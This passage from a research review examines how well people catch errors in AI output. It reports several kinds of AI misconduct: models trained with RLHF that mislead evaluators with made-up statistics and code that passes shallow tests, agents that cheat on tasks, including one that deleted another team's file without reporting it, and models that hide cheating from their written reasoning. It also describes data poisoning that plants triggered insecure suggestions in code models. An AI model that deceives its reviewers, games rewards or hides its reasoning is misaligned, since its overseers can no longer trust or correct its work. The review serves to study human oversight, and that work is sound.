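On every problem, people with the assistant were more confident on average that their answer was secure. The evidence that they wrote less secure code is weaker than it looks in the table. When Perry and colleagues controlled for experience and security courses and corrected for multiple tests, the assistant's effect was not significant on any single problem and narrowly missed significance across all of them (p = 0.056).

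Among people with the assistant, those who wrote secure solutions trusted it less. On the file problem, their average trust rating was 1.5, compared with 4.0 for those with insecure solutions. The 1.5 average comes from only about four people. Security knowledge may also explain the difference, since anyone who knows enough to write a secure answer has better reasons to distrust a bad one. The ratings therefore don't show that distrust made people check the assistant's code.

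Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues found a smaller effect in *Lost at C* (2022). They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C. The students worked at home, with or without suggestions from a Codex model. Those with suggestions produced serious security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than students without them. Of the bugs in their programs, 63% were in code they had written themselves and 36% were in suggestions they had accepted.

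Perry and colleagues point out that their results were mixed for C, the only language in Sandoval and colleagues' experiment, and that the harm appeared in Python and JavaScript. They also picked problems that invite well-known security mistakes and allowed two hours, whereas Sandoval and colleagues' students had two weeks and ready-made tests. Both experiments are dated, since assistants have changed a great deal. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%.

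Neither experiment varied what participants knew about the model's training, but Sandoval and colleagues describe a flaw that comes from such training. Much old public code protects passwords with MD5, which experts have since broken, and a model that learns from this code will suggest MD5 too. A developer who knows that the model learned from years of public code has a reason to check its suggestions for outdated security methods.

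### An assistant with poisoned training data

Outdated examples get into training data by accident, but in data poisoning an attacker adds harmful examples on purpose so that the model learns to do what the attacker wants. This is possible because developers often train code models on public code, which anyone can publish. A poisoned model may behave normally until a request contains a particular word or phrase, and only then suggest insecure code. Its general performance stays good, so a reviewer who relies on its track record will be misled. In this case, knowing how the model was trained could help the reviewer more than knowing how well it has performed.

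Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, studied how professional developers handle a coding model poisoned to suggest insecure code. The 30 participants had ten years of programming experience on average, and 12 worked in security. Each completed three tasks: encrypting social security numbers, fetching student records from a database, and looking up a website's network address. Ten used a tool that generated code from a written request, ten used one that completed code as they typed, and ten had no AI tool. Both tools used the same model, which Oh and colleagues had poisoned for these tasks.

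They looked for four weaknesses. The two in the encryption task were a fixed key written into the program and an encryption mode known to be weak. In the database task, a user could insert commands into the query, and in the lookup task, a user could insert operating system commands into the website's name. The table shows how many developers left each weakness in their code and, in brackets, the share who took it from the tool's suggestion.

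| Weakness | Code generator | Code completion | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Commands in the database query | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| Commands in the website name | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

The ten developers using the generator each had four chances to adopt a poisoned suggestion, one per weakness, and they did so 33 times out of 40. On the database task, though, nine of the ten developers without a tool made the same mistake. Most participants knew database queries from their jobs and felt more confident about this task than about the others. The generator's users may have seen nothing wrong with a suggestion that resembled what they would have written.

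Developers without a tool did much better on the other tasks, but the differences between the groups reflect where developers got their code more than how well they reviewed it. Four of those without a tool started from the same web page, which happened to show a secure way to encrypt. The eight who avoided the flaw in the lookup task used a function that is safe by default, without considering the unsafe option. Developers with the completion tool also tended to search the web first and copy what they found, so they had less use for the tool's suggestions.

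The experiment also had no group with an unpoisoned assistant, so it can't separate the harm from poisoning from the harm of relying on any assistant that sometimes suggests insecure code.

### Would a warning have helped?

Oh and colleagues did not tell the developers about the tampering, because they wanted to see how people normally work. They still conclude that developers review suggestions more carefully if they understand security flaws and know that AI tools can suggest insecure code. They base this on interviews and on three of the ten developers who used the generator.

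Each of the three avoided two of the four weaknesses, while the other seven avoided none. One changed the encryption mode and wrote her own code for the lookup task, because she had noticed that starting with the tool made its answer seem like the only one. She still used the fixed key. Another, a security specialist, protected the database query and the lookup but accepted both encryption flaws after trying to generate a random key and running short of time. The third hesitated because he "wasn't too sure if the tool was reliable", meaning whether the code would work. He said he would have used it without hesitation if he had known that it did. None of the reasons Oh and colleagues quote concerns the model's training.

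The security specialists' results give some reason to doubt that awareness is enough. None of the eight who had an AI tool used a secure key, whereas two of the 12 other developers did. Interviews showed that most specialists already knew about the kinds of flaw involved, and some had guessed that the study was about security. But most were unfamiliar with secure encryption practice, and they said they had concentrated on getting the programs to work in the time available, either of which could have kept them from using what they knew.

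Oh and colleagues also surveyed 238 people, mostly students. Among those who answered a follow-up question, 91.9% were unfamiliar with poisoning attacks. Of the 151 who explained why they trusted code-completion tools, 20 said the suggestions came from official documentation. Such tools may also learn from unchecked public code, so this belief could make people less careful without good reason.

Testing whether a warning helps would require giving it to some developers and not to others. One version could say only that somebody may have tampered with the model, and another could add that the model suggests weak encryption. Oh and colleagues built their tool to give bad advice on the points they scored, so the experiment would also need requests that the tool answered soundly, to measure false alarms.

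### Telling developers that a language model wrote the code

One experiment varied what developers knew, but only about who had written the code. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people, mostly students, to check and repair three small Java programs (a path-finding puzzle, a calculator and a zoo-management system). GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had written parts of each program, and the researchers had chosen requests that led it to make typical mistakes. In the zoo program, for example, it gave a lion feathers. The programs contained 12 bugs in total, and participants had 20 minutes for each program.

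Half of the participants were told beforehand that Copilot had written the code. The other 14 were told nothing about its origin, and 11 of them said afterwards that they had not realised a language model wrote it. All participants could use Copilot to repair the code, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

| Average | Told that Copilot wrote the code | Not told | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 57.7% | 44.6% | 0.042 |
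| Time with eyes fixed on one spot | 254 seconds | 207 seconds | 0.050 |
| Self-rated effort | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.042 |
| Searches to trace how code connects | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.078 |
| Uses of Copilot | 11.2 | 6.1 | 0.093 |

Participants who knew the code's origin fixed about seven of the 12 bugs, and the others fixed about five. The informed participants also looked longer and reported more effort. The last two differences in the table are only suggestive, and with so many measures some would look significant by chance. Tang and colleagues also conclude that informed participants paid more attention to the comments in the code, which had served as Copilot's instructions. That result is hard to interpret because the paper describes the underlying figure as time on code divided by time on comments, in which case a higher value would mean relatively less time on comments. The difference was also not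 significant (p = 0.093).

A provenance label contains no information about a model's training data, rewards or any tampering, so it can help only by changing how hard people look or by reminding them of what they already believe about language models. Some participants said in interviews that Copilot gets details right but is weak on logic, so they would concentrate on the logic. But 20 of the 28 participants had never used Copilot before, and the interviews took place after the tasks, so many may have formed this opinion while repairing the code.

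Greater effort seems the more likely explanation. Informed participants did better on eight of the bugs, equally well on three and worse on one. If they had been looking for one kind of mistake, the gains should have been concentrated in bugs of that kind. They may also have fixed more bugs because they used Copilot more. Either way, the result is not evidence that facts about a model's training would help. A study could test this by telling a third group both that Copilot wrote the code and something about its training that predicts a specific kind of bug. If the training information helped, this group would find more bugs of that kind than people who knew only that Copilot wrote the code.

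Tang and colleagues did not count false alarms (changes to code that was already correct), so informed participants may just have been more willing to change code.

### Labels in professional code review

Newer experiments with working programmers give mixed support to the idea that a label makes people look harder. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) showed 32 practitioners four files of human-written code and falsely labelled some passages as AI-generated. Each of these passages had the label for some participants and not for others. People looked longer at labelled passages, up to 60% longer when the code was complex, but their eye movements showed no sign of closer reading. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files to make the reviews realistic but did not measure whether participants found them.

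An experiment by Singh and colleagues did measure this. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labelled as the work of a human or an AI. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. The sample was much larger than Tang and colleagues' sample, so the benefit found in that earlier study may have been due to chance. However, the tasks also differed. Tang and colleagues' participants had up to 20 minutes per program to look for bugs and fix them, so extra effort had more opportunity to improve their results.

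Labels showing whether an author used AI also seem to have little effect on ratings where everyone uses it. Code-review tools increasingly display these labels, and AI reviewers can read them too. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code. Each piece came with a short message saying whether the author had used AI and whether the author was a junior or a very senior engineer. The AI label changed neither the ratings nor the number of comments, but engineers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when told the author was junior.

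Nearly all of these engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code. In an earlier experiment at a Chinese technology company, Gai and colleagues found that reviewers thought less of engineers who used AI, but the whole effect came from reviewers who had not adopted it. Some of the Microsoft engineers may also have overlooked the label, and the researchers did not check whether they had noticed it. Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, eight in all, but Butler and colleagues counted the engineers' comments, not the bugs they found. Some comments may have been about other things, such as variable names.

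A label can also change a decision without giving any information about errors. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two repairs for each of four security flaws. After each choice, the researchers told participants that a human had written one repair and an AI the other, although language models had written both, and let them change their minds. Most participants ignored the labels, but some switched to the supposedly human repair, and a few admitted that they switched because of the label. The researchers had assigned the labels without regard to quality, so switching because of them was as likely to lead to the worse repair as to the better one.

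Programmers say they are much stricter with AI-written code than these experiments suggest. In Rahman and colleagues' own survey of 239 practitioners, 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving it. If some doubt remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. The survey asked about whole changes by AI agents, while the experiments mostly used short passages, so programmers may really be stricter at work, though they may also overestimate how strict they are.

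### Active and confident reviewers who miss the defect

People who oversee coding agents can misjudge how well they check the code. Agents write and edit whole programs with little human involvement, so reviewers often haven't followed how the code was written. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with such an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed the provided tests and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, it passed the tests but had a "silent" defect that broke one of the written requirements. The researchers warned all participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

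Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident in programs that remained defective as in those they had fixed.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required tests, but much of it could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example provided or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The table shows how far participants got in each half of the experiment.

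| Cases with a silent defect | First half (36) | Second half (35) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it, by this or another route | 10 | 18 |

The largest loss came between general and specific checking. Telling reviewers about a flaw that training left in a model could help here, because it would suggest what to test. It would help less at the next steps. In five cases, participants produced output that showed the defect but did not recognise it, like the students in the Berlin life-support experiment who opened the right gauges and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. Skill also mattered, with Python beginners fixing 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixing 57%.

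Participants checked no more often in the second half, but they recognised significantly more defects. They had seen the results of their first three programs before it began, and may have learned from this feedback what to look for. Every participant got the feedback, so practice could also explain the improvement.

Seeing the agent fail openly had a less certain effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that immediately followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. If it is reliable, these participants became less vigilant much faster than the Berlin students, who were still checking thoroughly after 20 correct diagnoses.

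Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though part of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself. They also went longer without typing when they succeeded, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. The rate and size of their eye movements did not reliably distinguish success from failure. The longer looking times in Khojah and colleagues' experiment are therefore encouraging but don't establish that the label helped anyone find a fault.

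Participants in this experiment learned nothing about how the agent's model was trained, and the researchers planted the silent defects themselves. A model could also learn to write code with such defects without tampering, if RLHF rewarded it for programs that merely looked right to human raters.

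## Evaluators judging models trained to win human approval

In the poisoning and silent-defect experiments, researchers chose the errors, but RLHF can change a model's errors without anyone intending it. A reviewer who knows how an earlier version went wrong may then look for mistakes the new version no longer makes.

### How RLHF works

After the first stage of its training, a language model only continues text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a large model that received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then ran on about the governor of Florida and a law on internet gambling. RLHF helps turn such a model into one that answers questions, in three steps:

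1. People judge samples of the model's output. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users see two models' answers to their own prompt and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments, because asking people about every output would cost too much.
3. The language model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

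The developers want correct answers, but the reward model only predicts approval. If raters overlook a kind of error, the reward model learns not to penalise it. Suppose raters in a hurry approve 60% of clumsy correct answers and 70% of fluent wrong ones. Training will then favour the fluent wrong answers. Raters do seem to have such weaknesses. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier research found people approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long.

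### The same questions before and after training

Wen and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. The program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

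The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model with RLHF. One used a task-specific reward model, which imitated people's judgments of arguments about such passages. The other used a general reward model based on choices from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs in much the same way, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests each.

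The evaluators were 35 freelancers experienced in reading tasks and 10 students experienced in Python. The freelancers had three minutes per question and could read the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. Wen and colleagues had already dismissed candidates who were careless or agreed blindly with the model, so these evaluators were probably better than typical ones.

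| Task and reward | All outputs approved | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Questions, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

Evaluators' approval of wrong outputs rose by 24.1 points for questions with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points for programs, while the outputs' correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance.

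Wen and colleagues call the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved the "false positive rate", which is easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate. They treat a correct output as the positive case, so their false positive is an error that the evaluator missed, and their rate is one minus the hit rate, as in the last column. They calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, which makes the comparison fair. They counted "unsure" as a rejection, so the hit rates include some errors that evaluators did not positively identify.

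The paper doesn't give a false-alarm rate, but its other figures show which outputs gained approval. Let x be the rise in approved wrong outputs and y the rise in approved correct ones, both in percentage points of all outputs. Approving one more wrong output adds an error, and approving one more correct output removes one. If correctness stays the same, then

x + y = rise in approval

x − y = rise in error rate

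For programs, incorrect outputs gained about 14 points of approval and correct outputs gained about zero. For questions with the general reward, incorrect outputs gained 8.4 points and correct ones gained 1.0. With the task-specific reward, incorrect outputs gained 10.8 points and correct ones lost 4.8. Evaluators who had only become more lenient would have accepted more correct outputs too, so their ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones (d′) must have fallen. The generated explanations in Irons and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, mostly changed people's threshold.

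Lack of effort doesn't explain why evaluators made more errors after the model was trained with RLHF. On questions, they used the full three minutes for both the original model and the RLHF model. On programs, they spent slightly longer checking the RLHF model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. A few gullible evaluators don't explain the increase either, because the error rate rose for 71% to 90% of individual evaluators, depending on the setting.

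Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness itself. Correctness improved, and these models' wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the models to mislead evaluators.

### How the wrong answers changed

Before RLHF, the question-answering model's wrong answers were often easy to spot. It might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, or invent evidence that had nothing to do with its choice. After RLHF, it still invented evidence, but more convincingly. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Its arguments also became more consistent and their fallacies subtler. It sometimes quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a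 wrong answer, which could mislead even evaluators who checked the quotations.

RLHF changed wrong programs in a similar way. Before RLHF, they typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. Evaluators often began by looking for code that would crash on unusual input, and the programs written after RLHF contained less of it. These programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators found them harder to read and relied more on tests. One passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The pre-RLHF model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

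An evaluator with long experience of the first model would have learned that bad arguments contradict themselves and bad programs fail quickly. Those signs became less reliable after RLHF, and an evaluator who didn't see them could be falsely reassured. The Berlin students' experience didn't carry over to a different kind of failure either, but here the failures changed while the task stayed the same.

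Software that looks for errors can go out of date in the same way. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier version had scored 99.3%, on a scale where guessing scores 50%, when tested on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. The detector did little better than guessing on the model after RLHF.

### Flaws in the training

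Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that the training was typical of RLHF. They had planned to build on the experiment, but noticed that their retrained model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time. They traced this to the code, which gave the model only the first 482 tokens or so of each passage during training, about a tenth of the average length. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question.

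The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. Training on such rewards can improve a model's arguments but can hardly teach it to answer correctly.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, giving both models the full passages. They also switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text accounts for most of the difference.

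Wen and colleagues defend the missing information as realistic, since human raters often cannot check long texts either. Chandna and colleagues reply that Wen's paper never mentions the missing information and presents the setup as standard practice. They still consider the general risk plausible, and say that training on user feedback has made models in commercial products misleading.

Their criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF fails to improve correctness. It weakens the findings about people less, because Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the whole passage and still approved many more wrong answers from the model after RLHF than before. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat this part of the experiment, so nobody knows whether their more accurate model's errors would be unusually persuasive. They also did not retrain a model with the task-specific reward, although that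 reward model lacked the passage too.

This criticism applies less to the results for programs, but they have other problems. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short in training, and a length limit may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. The reward also came from simple tests rather than from people, so the experiment gives only indirect evidence of what training on human approval does to programs. Still, the reward's correlation with evaluators' judgments (0.59) was nearly as high as the correlation between different evaluators' judgments (0.63).

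### What "trained on human feedback" tells a reviewer

A reviewer who hears that a model was trained on human feedback might infer that it is better, or that its remaining errors are more persuasive, and both can be true. Suppose RLHF improves accuracy from 49% to 72%, as in the corrected experiment, while the share of wrong answers that a reviewer approves rises from 47% to 70%, as in the original one. Out of 100 answers, the reviewer would miss about 24 errors before RLHF and 20 after it, because the model would make fewer errors even though the reviewer would catch a much smaller share of them.

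Other research gives some support to the second inference. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On a set of marketplace scenarios, the model also made more unverified claims and did more "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how preference data can tilt a reward towards uncritical agreement with the user. A reviewer who shares the user's mistaken belief would be unlikely to notice when the model wrongly agrees with it. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that a flawed reward can make a model switch abruptly, rather than gradually, to a different, persuasive style of answering. If so, reviewers might get little warning that their beliefs about its errors were out of date.

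None of this establishes that reviewers catch more errors when they know about RLHF. Wen and colleagues did not tell evaluators whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, so their experiment shows how training changed the errors but not whether knowing about the training would have helped. Chandna and colleagues had no human evaluators. To test this fairly, researchers would need to show evaluators outputs from both models, tell only some evaluators about the RLHF, and count rejections of correct outputs as well as wrong ones.

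Telling reviewers only that a model had RLHF would probably do little. It resembles the instruction to be sceptical in Peters and Scharlau's experiments, which barely changed how much wrong advice people rejected. Details of the reward could be far more useful. A reviewer who learns that training rewarded programs for passing two simple tests knows that passing such tests is weak evidence of correctness, and can try large numbers or awkward text instead. A reviewer who knows that the reward model never saw the passage has a reason to look up every quotation. Reviewers can learn from such details which checks to distrust, but not which outputs are wrong, which the ruler in the skin-cancer example does reveal.

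Reviewers would still need time to act on the information. Few people can read several thousand words in three minutes, and a quotation can be genuine but misleading. Reviewers often know that a model is usually right, which gives them a reason to check less.

### Cheating rates and written reasoning

"Trained with reinforcement learning" covers both RLHF and training in which software rewards a model for completing tasks, such as making a program pass its tests. Either kind can teach a model reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the developers wanted. Developers now train nearly all leading models with reinforcement learning, but these models vary widely in how often they reward hack.

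The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheated while working as agents on ordinary tasks. Each figure is the share of runs in which a model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it. The figures below for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (Eastmoney, 2026), a Chinese news report on the tests.

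| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

In 100 runs like these, a reviewer should expect about one case of cheating from the first model and 63 from the last. The developer's name isn't enough to predict how often a model will cheat either, since the three Google DeepMind models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Small differences may be due to chance. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%.

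These rates are performance information, and they depend on the task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, cites a set of programming tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A low rate on one set of tasks therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. A cheating rate also doesn't show how many cases reviewers would catch, because a model that rarely cheats may hide it well.

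Reviewers who suspect cheating can often read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but how far they can rely on it depends on the training. If training rewards only the final result, the model gains nothing directly by making its reasoning look innocent, so a plan to cheat may appear there in plain words. If training also penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may either stop cheating or keep cheating without writing about it, so reasoning that shows no sign of cheating is much weaker evidence of honest work. Even without this penalty, the written reasoning may leave out what really determined the answer. Reviewers therefore need to know whether the developer rewarded or penalised the reasoning itself. Some developers discuss this in the reports they publish with a new model, while others say little about it. Some products also show only a summary of the reasoning, which may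 omit a telling detail.

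## Judges told that a language model is usually right

Scalable oversight is the search for ways for weaker reviewers to judge the work of more capable models. Reviewers who cannot work out an answer themselves have little to rely on except the model's arguments and reputation. If they are told, accurately, that the model is usually right, they have a reason to accept every answer, including the wrong ones.

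In "sandwiching", an idea from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, researchers pick tasks on which a present model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts, and see how well ordinary people do with the model's help. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a simple version in which people chatted with a language model while answering four-choice questions. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often require specialist knowledge. Others came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, which was too little time to read the story.

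| Correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

Bowman and colleagues found that people using the model did clearly better than people or the model alone. They tested only five people on each task and excluded one of the five for scoring far above the others without help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which people overseeing a more capable model could not. They were told that anyone who simply asked the assistant for the answer would get "less than three quarters right".

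### What participants already knew

Bowman and colleagues thought that participants had gained from questioning the model skilfully, for instance by restarting the conversation to see if the model contradicted itself. But when Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation bias*, they found that participants sent more messages on MMLU questions they got wrong (5.6 on average) than on those they got right (4.5). In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 5.8 and 3.6. The conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), reports that accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages.

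Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. A rough calculation shows that this could explain why participants scored 75.4% with the model. If participants either know an answer or guess among the four choices, they must know about 43% of the answers to score 57.2% alone, because 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 ≈ 0.57. If they copy the model on the other questions, and it is right on 57.2% of those, they will score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76.

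The calculation assumes that the model is as accurate on questions people can't answer as on those they can, which is probably too favorable to the model. The message counts aren't conclusive either, since a hard question can cause both a long conversation and a wrong answer. The explanation also doesn't fit QuALITY, where participants could not have known the stories in advance and the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy. On that task, participants reported checking the model by asking it for quotations and then searching the text for them.

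If the explanation is right for MMLU, participants did well on it without having to detect the model's errors, and their advantage would shrink as models learned more of what people know.

### Reading arguments for both sides

Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few people could answer, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. In their first study, 192 online participants acted as judges. Each judge got one question on each subject, with two possible answers per question. Judges stated how probable they thought each answer was, questioned a language model for as long as they liked, and then stated their probabilities again. They could not search the web.

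The judges chatted with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Each judge had four questions, exactly three of which the model had answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly. A tutorial told all the judges that the assistant was right most of the time but not always. Before the chat, half of them also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the arguments to GPT-4 in the main text, but their appendix on the materials attributes both the arguments and the 75% accuracy to GPT-3.5.

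Judges were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% after it. They would have scored 75% by copying the model's answer every time, and the difference was statistically significant.

In the published counts, each judge faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 judges ended with the correct answer, a hit rate of 37.5%. To reach 71% overall, judges must have been right on about 82% of the other questions, so their false-alarm rate was about 18%. These two rates give a d′ of only about 0.6. Compared with copying all of the model's answers, judges gained about 9 points of accuracy by catching errors and lost about 13 by rejecting correct answers.

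Even this hit rate overstates how often judges caught the model's errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model gave the correct answer during the chat, so there was no error to catch. In 40, judges got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the answer from several replies. The rest were mostly luck or mistaken clicks.

Recchia and colleagues measured how far judges moved towards the model's answer in log-odds. If a judge gives an answer probability *p*, then

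log-odds = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

Movement is the log-odds of the model's answer after the chat minus the log-odds before it. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% about 1, and 88% about 2. Steps from 50% to 73% and from 73% to 88% are equal on this scale because each multiplies the odds by the same amount.

| Judges' movement towards the model's answer | Change in log-odds | Where a judge starting at 50% would end |
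|---|---|---|
| Model right | 1.51 | 82% |
| Model wrong | 0.80 | 69% |
| Had read both arguments | 1.07 | 74% |
| Had not read them | 1.60 | 83% |

Judges thus had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and those who had read both arguments moved less. The arguments may have made them better at judging answers, or only more cautious. A planned test found no sign that reading the arguments widened the gap between movement towards right answers and movement towards wrong ones (p = 0.48). But judges who had read them were significantly more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong (p < 0.001). This second analysis was exploratory rather than planned, so it needs repeating.

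The arguments produced no clear overall gain. Judges scored 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, but the planned test found no significant difference in how much the two groups improved. Judges without the arguments were also better calibrated. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and actual outcomes, was 0.329, compared with 0.376 for judges with the arguments (lower is better). Recchia and colleagues attribute this to these judges' greater confidence in a model that was usually right. The same confidence in a less accurate model could have made their calibration worse.

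### Why research raised confidence in wrong answers

Judges in the first study had little time and could consult only the model. For the second, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in Britain, who each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. One question asked which of two Lojban sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." Judges gave their probabilities, read an answer that GPT-4 had reasoned out step by step, and gave their probabilities again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final judgment. All of them knew that the AI's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". As in the first study, the answers were correct 75% of the time.

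Half the judges also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, such as what a particular Lojban word means. This guidance didn't help, as judges who had it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%. In the first wave of 67 people, those with guidance did significantly worse (72% against 74%). The difference disappeared in a second wave of 39, after the researchers added a $15 bonus for each correct answer and changed the instructions. Across both waves, judges with guidance moved less than the others towards the model's answer when it was right, but just as far when it was wrong.

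Doing research roughly doubled the odds that judges gave to the correct answer, on average. But it raised their confidence in the model's answer even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. Judges could find support for some claims in a wrong answer and take it as support for the answer's conclusion.

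The judges' explanations, quoted in the conference version, fit this account. One found "no information which specifically disputed the answer" and concluded that the AI must be right. Another could not follow a legal question and leaned towards the AI's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct". The reliability statement was true, but this judge used it as a reason to accept a wrong answer.

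For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, subject experts thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to point a non-expert in a useful direction.

Some of the rise in confidence may have been reasonable. Suppose a judge starts out 75% sure of an answer, and research would turn up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones. A judge who finds no contradiction should then be

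(0.75 × 0.95) ÷ (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.70) ≈ 80%

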